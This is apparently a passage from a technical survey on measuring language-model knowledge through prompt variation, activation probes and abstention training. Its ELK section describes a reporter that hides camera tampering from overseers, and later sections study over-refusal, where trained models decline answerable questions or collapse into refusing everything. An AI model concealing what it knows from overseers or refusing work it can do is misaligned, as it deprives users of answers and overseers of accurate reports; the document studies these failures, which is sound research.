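Some recent studies already repeat the same prompt. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses three runs because one isn't enough to estimate the noise. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) asks each question with ten random seeds in one wording, and separately in 30 wordings at temperature zero. If a model gives fewer than two valid replies, the study records the spread as undefined instead of zero, so a model that refuses to answer doesn't look perfectly stable. The seed and wording tests use different decoding settings, so the wording results may still reflect near-ties between answers that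 the seed test doesn't capture.

### How many wordings and samples to pay for

The best design depends on what the experimenter wants to know. For the average score over $N$ questions, $V$ templates and $R$ replies to each combination, the model gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{interaction}}}{NV} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{sampling}}}{NVR}.$$

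Suppose the four variances are 0.15, 0.0004, 0.04 and 0.06. The second means that average accuracy typically differs by about two points between templates. With a budget of 1,000 replies, the standard error of the average (its typical distance from the true value) is:

| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 questions, one template, one reply each | 2.5 points |
| 500 questions, two templates, one reply each | 2.4 points |
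| 250 questions, four templates, one reply each | 2.8 points |
| 125 questions, one template, eight replies each | 4.4 points |
| 1,000 questions, each with its own randomly chosen template | 1.6 points |

Repeating each question eight times is the worst choice here, because it leaves too few questions. The random design is best, but it needs a large pool of templates and can't show how wording affects the answers to any one question.

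In the first design, an experimenter who calculated the error only from the spread of results across questions would get 1.6 points instead of 2.5. With 10,000 questions, the calculated error would fall to 0.5 points, but the true error would still be 2.1, because extra questions don't correct for an unusual template. Messing found this problem in real data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' replies. Intervals based on one judge and one prompt were supposed to contain the target value 95% of the time, but with 2,000 comparisons they did so only 78% of the time.

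In Messing's MMLU experiment, spending the budget on three replies per question gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from a design based on a small pilot study. That design spent the budget on more questions first, then on more templates once there were no questions left to add.

Wang, by contrast, recommends averaging several replies to each question, because Wang compares two models on the same questions. If a question is hard for both models, its difficulty largely cancels out in the comparison, and sampling noise becomes more important. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference between two models that score around 50% must be about 11 points to be statistically significant if the experimenter doesn't pair the results by question. Pairing them and averaging several replies reduces this to two to four points.

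Comparing two wordings has the same structure as Wang's comparison of two models. The experimenter should ask every question in both wordings, sample several replies to each version, and compare the results question by question.

Listing the specific facts a model knows in one wording but not another is harder, because a study can't average over questions. One solution is to count a change only when the results are far apart, for example when at least seven of eight replies are correct in one wording and at most one is correct in the other. For a model that is right half the time in both wordings, this reduces the chance of a false change from 46% to about 0.25%. But if the true rates are 90% and 20%, as they are for the Oasis questions about the club and the band, the stricter rule detects the change only about 41% of the time.

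## Reading knowledge from internal activations

Most of the tests described so far score a model's replies, so their results can change with the wording, the language or the decoding rule. A probe, a small classifier like those Allen-Zhu and Li trained, uses the model's activations instead of its reply. In principle, it could show that a model has stored the Oasis fact even if every sampled answer names the Haçienda.

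### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, an Alignment Research Center report (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), describes a general version of this problem. In its example, a model predicts what a set of cameras will show, and a planning program looks for actions that lead to good-looking footage, some of which involve tampering with the cameras. The model may have information about the tampering, because tampering affects the footage, but a person who sees only the predicted footage can't tell that it happened. The problem is how to train the model to report the information it has about events off screen.

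An obvious approach is to train a "reporter", an extra component that reads the model's internal state and answers questions, on cases where people know the answers. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates a problem with this, using an example in which a thief takes a diamond and hacks the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there. A reporter that passes on the model's information, called a direct translator, would answer that the diamond is gone, while a human simulator, which gives the answer a person would reach from the footage, would answer that it is still there. The two give the same answer whenever the footage is accurate, so training on those cases can't distinguish them.

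The center received 197 proposals for solving the problem and awarded prizes to 32, but it described counterexamples to the main approaches. For example, one approach rewards reporters whose answers vary even when the footage looks the same. A human simulator could earn this reward by using the model's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the footage.

Language models trained on human writing raise a similar difficulty. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a story in which a character answers a factual question incorrectly. The model may lack the answer, or it may predict that the character wouldn't know it. The text is the same in both cases, but the activations might differ.

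### Looking for truth without labels

In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without labels for which answers are true. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) explains and tests the method.

The experimenter turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Did Oasis play their first gig at the Boardwalk? Yes" and the same question followed by "No". They run the model on both texts and record its activations at one layer. They then subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, do the same for the "No" texts, and rescale both groups. This makes it harder for the probe to succeed just by recognising the last word.

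The probe converts the activations for each text into a number between 0 and 1. Let $p_i^+$ be the number for the "Yes" version of question $i$ and $p_i^-$ the number for the "No" version. If these numbers are probabilities that the texts are true, they should add up to 1. Training minimises

$$L = \sum_i \Big( \big[p_i^+ - (1-p_i^-)\big]^2 + \min\{p_i^+,\,p_i^-\}^2 \Big).$$

The squared difference penalises pairs that don't add up to 1. The minimum penalises a probe that satisfies this rule by giving both versions 0.5. Three invented results for a single question show how the two penalties work:

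| "Yes" version | "No" version | Penalty for inconsistency | Penalty for indecision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

Swapping 0.9 and 0.1 in the top row leaves the total unchanged, so the total doesn't show which side means "true". Burns and colleagues use labelled answers at the end to determine which side does.

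Farquhar and colleagues prove that the problem goes much deeper. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters. A probe could give 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version when the number is even, and do the reverse when it is odd. Every pair adds up to 1 and the smaller number is always 0, so the loss is zero, the lowest possible value. They also prove that for any CCS probe and any way of sorting the questions, another probe sorts them that way with exactly the same loss. (This second proof uses a slightly corrected version of the formula.)

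The proofs show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. A CCS probe can only use a weighted sum of the activations, which may not reveal how many letters a question has. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested which properties the method finds in practice. In their main examples, they gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and the probe was supposed to detect whether each review was positive.

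The researchers first added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the CCS probes instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy, and which ones did depended only on the random numbers used at the start of training. Two standard methods for finding patterns in unlabelled data also detected the added word.

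In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and stated her opinion of the review. The probes learned Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. When the prompt only described Alice's views in general, almost half of the CCS probes still learned her opinion on the topic of those views.

The experiment with Alice resembles the problem of the human simulator, because the probe finds what somebody in the text believes. The prompt makes this likely, because if everyone is expected to copy Alice, her opinion helps predict what the next speaker will say. But ordinary text is also full of opinions that help predict the next word, and nothing in a method trained without labels favours the truth over any of them.

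A plot of the activations also showed a weaker grouping by sentiment, so they still contained some information about the reviews themselves. A probe trained on labelled reviews could use that information and ignore the word "banana". People can also train such a probe on factual questions with known answers, but not on the tampered-camera case, where they don't have the right labels.

### Correct answers that the model never gives

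Gekhman and colleagues used labelled answers to look for hidden knowledge, which they define as how much better a probe ranks correct answers than any score based on the model's output probabilities does. They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions of four types, such as who wrote a book, with answers that are hard to guess.

Each model answered every question once with greedy decoding and 1,000 times by sampling at temperature 1, and an LLM judge graded the answers. In 64% of cases, the samples didn't include the reference answer, so the researchers added it. They dropped the roughly 8% of questions for which all the sampled answers were correct, because there were no incorrect answers to rank below the correct ones.

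They then scored every answer on the list with the four methods from the Volvo B58 example. Three were based on output probabilities, and the fourth was a linear probe applied to the model's activations for the question and answer together.

Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on about 2,000 other questions, most of which the model answered correctly with greedy decoding. For each of these, they used the correct greedy answer and a wrong answer sampled at high temperature. They wanted the probe to learn from cases where the model probably had information about which answer was right.

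For all three models and all four types of question, the probe ranked the answers better than any of the output-based scores. On average, it ranked the correct answer above the incorrect one in 40% more pairs than the best of those scores did. This gap is relative, so a rise from 50% to 70% of pairs would count as 40%. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

Gemma's scores for the Volvo B58 question show how little confidence a perfect ranking can involve:

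| Answer | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

The probe ranked both correct answers above the wrong ones, but it gave "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being correct, and "Volvo" scored only slightly higher than "BMW Group". A researcher who used the probe to label answers true or false, with the usual threshold of 0.5, would label all six false. The model itself could sometimes answer correctly. It never wrote "Volvo Buses", but "Volvo" had a probability of 0.012, so it should appear about 12 times in 1,000 samples.

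The probe sometimes ranked the reference answer first even when the model had given no correct answer. All the samples were wrong for 56% of questions. For 9% of all questions, every sample was wrong but the probe ranked the added reference answer above them. This share fell to 7.2% when the test also required the model to give the reference answer a probability below 1%.

Some of these cases could be luck. The 9% is about one in six of the questions with no correct samples, and a random ranking would put the correct answer first as often if each list had five wrong answers. With 50 wrong answers, it would do so only 2% of the time. The Volvo list has only four wrong answers, but a model that doesn't know who wrote a book or married someone will probably name dozens of people in 1,000 attempts, so luck is unlikely to explain most of the result.

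Alternatively, the probe may favour reference answers because they look different from the model's own answers. The reference answer "Volvo Buses" is a proper company name, while the model's "BMW engines" is an odd way to name a manufacturer. An experimenter could check this by adding the proper names of wrong companies that the model had never sampled and counting how often the probe ranked those first.

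### What the probe adds in practice

Gekhman and colleagues also used the probe to choose one of each model's sampled answers. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| How the answer is chosen | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Most common sample | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Highest probability of writing it | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
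| Highest probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Highest probe score, with the reference answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| A perfect judge of the samples | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

The probe improved on greedy decoding by 2.5 percentage points, a 12% relative gain, but beat the most common sample by only 1.7 points. Gemma had by far the largest gap in ranking, but its accuracy rose by just one point. A probe can put many more pairs in the right order without changing which answer comes first, so a large amount of hidden knowledge by this measure doesn't mean a better decoder would recover many correct answers.

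Adding the reference answer to the candidates raised average accuracy to 32%, but this requires someone to know the answer already. Gekhman and colleagues use the figure to show how much models could gain if they produced the right answer among their candidates.

The comparison also favours the probe because it was trained on labelled examples and the output-based scores weren't. The paper defines hidden knowledge as requiring the probe to beat every possible score based on output probabilities, but it tested only three. Asking the model to judge the answer worked better than the other two output scores in every case, and accounted for most of the difference between Llama's small gap and the larger ones. A better prompt for judging answers might close more of the gap.

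### Hidden, or hard to recall in one wording?

The experiment used only one wording per question, so another wording might have produced some of the missing answers. Calderon and colleagues suggest that knowledge that seems accessible only through the activations may be ordinary stored knowledge that a different prompt would bring out. They also consider it unresolved whether methods based on internal states reliably show what a model has stored, partly why they test storage through the model's replies.

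Under both explanations, the model has stored the fact. They differ on whether the model can't state it at all or just failed to state it when asked this way. The success of the judgement prompt gives some support to Calderon and colleagues, since it recovers information from the same model by asking a different question. However, that prompt supplies a candidate answer, and judging an answer is much easier than recalling one.

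If rewording affects rankings the way it affects accuracy, testing more wordings might not reduce the probe's average advantage much, but the facts that count as hidden would differ between wordings.

The strict criterion selects about 120 questions per model. A direct test would be to write ten paraphrases of each question and sample 100 answers to each paraphrase. This would take about 120,000 replies per model, compared with 1.7 million in the original experiment. If the missing answers appeared, that would show the original wording was the obstacle. If they didn't, the case for knowledge that the model can't express would be much stronger.

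### Typos, word order and translation

A probe bypasses decoding, but the activations it reads still depend on the text. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested how well activations separate true statements from false ones when the text looks unusual. They trained more than 2,000 probes on ten models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, and also had the models judge whether the statements were true.

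Haller and colleagues added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged sentences to sound like Yoda from "Star Wars", and translated them into French and Spanish. They measured how unusual the result was by its perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens $u_1, \dots, u_N$, this is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})\right).$$

If the model gives every token in a text a probability of one in 20, the text's perplexity is 20. For the OLMo models, whose training data is public, texts with higher perplexity tended to contain phrases that were rarer in that data.

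The researchers measured how well each method separated true statements from false ones using the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). On a set of simple statements with the original wording, Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of at least 0.96 with all three scoring methods. The AUC fell as the altered text became more unusual, and it fell more steeply when the model judged the statements itself than when a probe read its activations. The same pattern appeared on three other datasets, including when the researchers kept only questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form.

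When a probe trained on ordinary text fails on altered text, the activations may no longer separate true from false, or they may separate them in a way the probe hasn't learned. To distinguish these explanations, Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each kind of altered text. Negated statements can cause the second kind of failure. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was close to zero, which means that the probes almost always scored false statements above true ones. When Haller and colleagues trained a probe on negated statements, it separated true from false as well as one trained on the original statements did on those, so the activations still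 contained the information.

Even with new probes, typos are a doubtful test of knowledge because they can remove information. If a typo turns "Austria" into "Australia", a person would also judge the changed statement differently. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) shows how lost information can look like a worse representation. In an experiment on small models that combine the results of simulated studies, changing the data reduced the share of variance that a probe could explain from 0.64 to 0.40. But the most that any method could explain from the data also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. In both cases, the probe recovered about 80% of the available improvement over a simple baseline.

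Unusual word order and accurate translation preserve the fact, so they provide better evidence. Translation reduced the separation more than its perplexity would predict, which fits with models' difficulty recalling facts across languages. Some of the drop may come from machine translation errors.

The sizes of these effects are hard to interpret, though the downward direction is more consistent. Haller and colleagues summarise each decline as a slope, but for the same model, probe and dataset they give −1.76 in one analysis and −0.53 in another, presumably because the scales differ. They also didn't test natural paraphrases, because it is difficult to produce enough unusual ones without changing the meaning. The results show that probes are sensitive to some changes in the text, but not that their outputs would differ between "first gig" and "first concert".

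### How general is a direction for truth?

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark reported that models represent truth along a line in activation space, with true statements near one end and false ones near the other. They also found that a probe trained on one set of statements worked on others. If this "truth direction" were the same for all statements, a researcher could train a probe on easy facts and use it on statements whose truth nobody had checked.

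Poulis and colleagues gave four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters statements either alone or after an instruction such as "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the directions learned from the activations with and without the instruction were almost at right angles in Llama 3.1 8B. Different wordings of the instruction gave closely aligned directions, so the direction depended mostly on whether the prompt asked for a judgement at all.

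Two directions at right angles can both separate true statements from false ones, so a more useful test is to train a probe on statements alone and then apply it to the same kind of statement with the instruction added. The probe's AUC fell sharply only at some layers for simple facts, but it fell consistently for statements that require counting, such as how many cities on a list are in Germany.

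The instruction may change the activations because the model starts computing its reply. A probe at the end of the prompt could then be detecting the answer the model is about to give, so the probe's output would be much less independent of that answer than it seems. Poulis and colleagues didn't compare their probes' outputs with the models' replies, so their results can't show whether this happens.

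A probe's score also depends on the type of statement. A probe trained on statements about two cities scored only 0.57 on statements that require counting over five cities, while one trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82. But a probe trained on one-step arithmetic scored 0.96 on simple facts without any instruction, so some of what probes learn carries over between very different tasks.

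Garg also tested whether a classifier that used only short sequences of letters and words from the text could match the original truth probes. Its accuracy was close to chance on most of the datasets but reached 0.97 to 0.99 on two that compare numbers. A high probe score on those two datasets is therefore almost no evidence that the model represents truth.

The results across datasets support Marks and Tegmark. When Garg trained the text classifier on the number comparisons and tested it on statements about Spanish-English translations, its accuracy was 0.49, while the published probes reached 0.97. The wording that gives away the answer in the number comparisons doesn't help with the translations, so the probes must have used something beyond that wording. Their claim therefore holds for transfer between some sets of simple statements, but Poulis and colleagues show that it doesn't extend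 to every layer, prompt and task.

### More prompts or more questions

Researchers also use probe scores to compare models, which requires the score to depend more on the model than on the prompt. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested this requirement with probes meant to detect from activations whether a model is being evaluated, rather than probes for truthfulness. The method compares average activations for prompts that announce a test with those for prompts that describe ordinary use. Noël wrote six prompts of each kind, combined them into 36 pairs, and applied every pair to the same task text in four Qwen 2.5 models.

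Only 0.8% of the variance in the score came from which model was tested. Much more came from models responding differently to different prompts, so that the same wording can help one model and hurt another. Noël summarises this with a reliability coefficient, which is 1 if the scores reflect only lasting differences between models and 0 if they reflect none. With one pair of prompts, the coefficient was 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited prompts would raise it to 0.541.

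The 0.8% partly reflects the choice of models. The four models come from the same family and may differ little in the property being measured, so differences between them would account for little of the variance. The figure could be quite different for truthfulness, especially with probes that learn from labelled answers. But adding more items wouldn't help there either, for the same reason that extra questions don't correct for an unusual template.

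This is a reason for caution about the gaps of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama in the hidden-knowledge experiment. The probe outperformed the output-based scores for every model and type of question, so the evidence for a gap doesn't depend on a single comparison. The difference between the two models is less certain, because Gemma may have done worse with the particular wording of the questions. Repeating the questions in several wordings would test this.

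## Training models to say "I don't know"

Developers can train many models on the same questions and reference answers, but each model needs its own list of unknown questions, because one model may know a fact that another doesn't. The knowledge boundary is the line between the questions a model learns to answer and those it learns to decline. If a question was classed as known or unknown only because of its wording or a lucky sample, the model is still trained to answer or decline it accordingly.

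### Labels from the model's own answers

The simplest way to test whether a model knows an answer is to ask the question once. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) did this in *R-Tuning* with LLaMA models of up to 13 billion parameters. They labelled a question "certain" if the model's answer matched the reference and "uncertain" if it didn't. In their main version, the training text for both sets contains the correct answer, a question about whether the model is sure, and then "I am sure" or "I am unsure", depending on the set. They also tested a variant that replaces the answer with "I don't know", which is how later studies usually describe R-Tuning.

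The R-Tuning paper scored models by average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. On MMLU topics like those in its training, the 13B model scored 69 with R-Tuning and 52 with ordinary fine-tuning. But on unfamiliar topics from ParaRel, the 7B model scored 75 with R-Tuning and 78 without it.

They also tried labelling questions without the reference answers, by sampling ten replies to each question and marking the half with the most varied replies as uncertain. This generally worked better. However, if the reference answer is the Boardwalk and a model answers the Haçienda all ten times, its replies don't vary, so the question would be marked as certain and the model would be trained to answer that it is sure it was the Boardwalk.

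Whether a question is labeled as known depends heavily on the labeling rule. The table gives the chance that a question gets this label for each of four rates at which a model might answer it correctly.

| Rule for "known" | Right 1% of the time | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sampled answer is correct | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| More than half of eight are correct | about 0% | 0.04% | 36% | 99.5% |
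| At least one of eight is correct | 8% | 57% | 99.6% | about 100% |
| At least one of 256 is correct | 92% | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |

The last rule comes from *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which used it for a baseline also called R-Tuning. After this training, Llama 3.1 8B declined about 32% of questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. It declined 57% after training with the version used as a baseline in *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The training questions also differed, so the rule may not explain the whole gap, but a model doesn't necessarily learn the same boundary between answering and declining from two baselines with the same name.

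### Four categories instead of two

In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues published *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, which sorts questions into four categories. They put several different sets of worked examples in front of each question and used both greedy decoding and sampling:

- Highly known: the greedy answer is correct after every set of examples.
- Maybe known: the greedy answer is correct after some sets but not others.
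- Weakly known: the greedy answer is never correct, but a sampled one sometimes is.
- Unknown: no answer is ever correct.

The question's wording stayed the same, so the categories reflect sensitivity to the prompt template and the decoding rule, but not to paraphrase. For example, the Oasis fact could be highly known when the question asks for the club and only weakly known when it asks for the band.

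Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 to give the correct answers, using questions from one category at a time. The model learned the unknown facts slowly, and as it did, it got worse at questions it had previously answered correctly. Long training on weakly known facts also reduced its accuracy somewhat. Training on highly known facts did little harm but left the model weaker on the maybe-known questions. Training on maybe-known facts gave the best results overall.

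The borderline questions were the most useful for teaching a model to answer, but a developer who labels each question by a single reply would turn many of them into examples of "I don't know".

### Opposite labels for similar questions

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) report in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* that a model's accuracy fell from 45% to 29% on TriviaQA, and from 25% to 16% on Natural Questions, after it was trained on labels based only on correctness. The model was declining questions that it could have answered. They call this over-refusal and give two causes.

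First, similar questions get opposite labels. Zhu and colleagues found that many "unknown" questions produced almost the same activations in the model as a "known" one. In the invented Oasis data, the two wordings that ask for the club would get different labels 42% of the time if a developer sampled one answer to each. When the labels differ, the model learns to answer "the Boardwalk" to one question and "I don't know" to its paraphrase.

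The second cause is that the model changes during training while the labels stay fixed. Zhu and colleagues measured this by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on questions it already answered correctly and confidently, and then testing it again on MMLU. The probability of the correct option rose for 69% of the questions where it had started below 0.5. A rise from 0.10 to 0.12 would count, so the model didn't necessarily learn the answers to all of these questions. But a model can evidently improve on a question while it is still being trained to decline it.

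Their remedy is to drop "unknown" questions on which the model improves in this trial run, and to choose the rest by how consistent the answers are. The questions with the least consistent answers become the "I don't know" examples. This removes many contradictions, but it also tends to leave out questions that the model confidently gets wrong, where declining would help a user most.

An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, use a probe to find the ambiguous questions. Their method, GeoDe, has three steps. They first label 10,000 TriviaQA questions by whether the model answers correctly, and train a linear probe to predict the label from the model's activations $\mathbf{x}$. For each remaining question, they compute the distance from the probe's dividing line,

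$$d(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x} + b}{\lVert \mathbf{w} \rVert},$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are the numbers the probe has learned. They then keep only the quarter of questions farthest from the line, and train the model to answer those on the positive side and decline those on the negative side.

The table gives results for Qwen 3 8B. The score combines how well the trained model answers questions the original model got right and how well it declines to answer the rest.

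| Questions used for training | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection, labelled by one answer | 75.0 | 58.7 |
| Only those with ten correct or ten wrong samples | 76.2 | 60.0 |
| Quarter nearest the probe's line | 73.2 | 58.0 |
| Middle quarter | 74.6 | 58.4 |
| Farthest quarter | 77.6 | 61.6 |

The last three rows use the same number of questions, so they are good evidence that borderline examples do harm. The probe matters less than An and colleagues suggest. Asking each question ten times and dropping the mixed cases gives nearly half of the improvement without any probe. They call that method inferior to theirs, but when they apply their probe to the activations after the answer instead of before it, their method scores 75.6 and 60.0, which is no better than asking ten times.

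The test has the same weakness as the labels because it counts a question as known if the original model got it right in a single greedy reply. A trained model therefore loses credit for declining a question that the original model answered correctly by luck. Users will also still ask the borderline questions that GeoDe removes from training. The model has to extrapolate from the clear cases, with no guidance on where between them to stop answering.

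### Rewards and thresholds

Reinforcement learning doesn't need labels fixed in advance. The model replies to each question several times during training, a grader marks the replies, and training makes the better ones more likely. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ. A model that is right with probability $p$ can expect $p - \lambda(1-p)$ from answering, which is positive only if

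$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

With λ = 1 the threshold is 50%, and with λ = 4 it is 80%. In the Oasis example, the model is right 90%, 60%, 20% and 40% of the time on the four versions of the question. It should answer the first two if λ = 1 and only the first if λ = 4. The rule applies to each question rather than each fact, so the model should answer some wordings and decline others.

TruthRL uses this reward with λ = 1. Its best-known result, a fall in wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4%, comes from a test in which the model could read retrieved documents. In closed-book tests on the same benchmark, CRAG, Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers fell from 44.5% to 16.3%, while its correct answers fell only from 40.1% to 38.7%. Qwen 2.5 7B had a larger drop in correct answers, from 30.6% to 24.9%.

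Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for declining. If declining earns $a$ and λ = 1, the threshold for answering is $(1+a)/2$, so rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 set it at 25%, 50% and 75%. With these rewards, the model declined 15%, 24% and 34% of the questions respectively. They conclude that a neutral reward works best, but their evaluation score also gives zero for declining, which favours the neutral reward.

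### Known if any answer is correct

KARL replaces the fixed reward with one that depends on the whole group of replies. The model writes eight replies to each question, and KARL applies the pass@k rule, counting the question as known if at least one reply is correct. For a known question, correct answers get a reward of 1, while wrong answers and "I don't know" get −1. For an unknown question, "I don't know" gets 1 and wrong answers get −1.

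A question that the model answers correctly 10% of the time counts as known in 57% of groups of eight. Answering it earns −0.8 on average under the fixed reward, so the model should decline, but in those groups KARL penalises it for declining.

A rough calculation, which ignores how training rescales rewards within a group, suggests that KARL still favors declining over guessing when the model is rarely right. If the model gets a question right 10% of the time and the other seven replies all attempt an answer, at least one of those seven is correct 52% of the time. Declining then earns about −0.04 on average, compared with −0.8 for answering. The two methods differ more on questions that the model gets right 30% of the time. Answering earns −0.4 under either, but declining earns 0 under the fixed reward and −0.84 under KARL. With groups of eight, answering earns more than declining once accuracy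 exceeds about 20% under KARL, compared with 50% under the fixed reward.

That point also depends on how willing the model already is to answer. If it attempts the 30% question only one time in ten, the other seven replies will rarely include a correct answer, and declining earns about +0.62. Training therefore rewards a model that has become cautious for staying cautious about the same fact. To avoid this, Gao and colleagues add a first stage that simply rewards correct answers on half of the questions. When all questions used KARL's reward from the start, accuracy on Natural Questions was 36.0% instead of 42.7%.

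Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, use the group in a more graded way. They start with TruthRL's rewards and rescale them as usual, by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Then they add $1 - 2\hat p$ to the result for each "I don't know", where $\hat p$ is the share of attempted answers that were correct. Suppose a group has one correct answer, five wrong ones and two refusals. The rescaled rewards are:

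| Reply | TruthRL | KARL | TIAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.12 | 2.65 | 2.12 |
| "I don't know" | 0.71 | −0.38 | 1.37 |
| Wrong | −0.71 | −0.38 | −0.71 |

KARL teaches the model to decline less often after eight replies with one success and five failures, because it takes the success as a sign that the model can answer. TIAR gives more weight to the failures, so the same replies teach the model to decline more often.

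Gao and colleagues compared KARL with other methods on Natural Questions. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Method | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 | 41 |
| Fine-tuning on reference answers | 40.0 | 0.0 | 60.0 | 40 |
| R-Tuning | 24.8 | 56.8 | 18.4 | 57 |
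| RLKF (trained on preferences between replies) | 28.7 | 30.7 | 40.6 | 41 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 56 |
| Fixed reward, as in TruthRL | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 | 75 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 | 72 |

KARL gave more correct answers than the untrained model and less than a third as many wrong ones. With λ = 1, it scores 26.0 points to the fixed reward's 23.4, but the fixed reward scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 1.5 times the credit for a correct one.

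The model that was rewarded only for correct answers got 56.3% right, about 14 points more than KARL. The same original model could therefore have learned, from the same training questions, to answer many of the questions that KARL declines. KARL's "I don't know" responses reflect what one training method left it able and willing to answer, rather than a fixed stock of knowledge.

The evidence for TIAR is weaker. Its abstention score was better than the fixed reward's on only 17 of 31 datasets, and each result comes from a single training run. The benchmark also largely tests whether a model recognises questions that nobody could answer as asked, such as ones with a false premise, rather than whether it recognises gaps in its own knowledge.

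### When the model refuses everything

In some of Gao and colleagues' runs with the fixed reward, the model declined more and more questions until it declined them all. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and refusals, and in these groups refusals always receive an above-average reward. Once all eight replies in a group are "I don't know", they receive the same reward, so the model has nothing left to learn from. In their tests, the model began declining every question soonest when each training step used only 64 questions.

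Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why the usual safeguard doesn't prevent this. Developers normally add a penalty, the KL anchor, for straying too far from the original model. Let $\sigma(v)$ be the probability that the model attempts an answer, $q$ the chance that the answer is correct, $v_0$ the original value of $v$, and $\beta$ the strength of the anchor. In the simplest case, training pushes $v$ by

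$$\sigma(v)\,[1-\sigma(v)]\;\big[(1+\lambda)q - \lambda - \beta(v - v_0)\big].$$

The factor in front multiplies everything in the second bracket, both the reward and the pull back towards the original model. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand, so the pull is weak when the model rarely answers, which is when it is needed.

Models share parameters across questions, so penalties for errors on hard questions also make a model less willing to answer easy ones. Che and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions on which answering everything would lose points. They also tracked 500 separate questions that the model could answer. Within ten training steps, the median probability that it would attempt one fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right at least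 94% of the time. In a control run that removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000.

A developer could easily miss that a model is learning to refuse everything, because the reward curve goes up as it stops answering. Refusing earns zero, which is better than a negative score. The model can recover, but slowly. One 7B model answered almost no questions for roughly 6,000 training steps before it started answering again.

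Rescaling the rewards also cancels the intended penalty when a model rarely answers. If a group contains one wrong answer and seven refusals, the wrong answer's rescaled reward is −√7, or about −2.65, whether λ is 1 or 9, and the threshold moves to 50%. A developer who set λ = 4.5 because errors are harmful wants a threshold of 82%, but the model would learn to answer anything above 50%.

These experiments used training mixtures designed to meet the conditions for collapse, and required the model to choose between answering and refusing with its first token. A model also doesn't necessarily collapse into refusing every question when answering loses points on average. Llama 3.1 8B gets well under half of Natural Questions right, but the fixed-reward model in the KARL table answered 46% of them.

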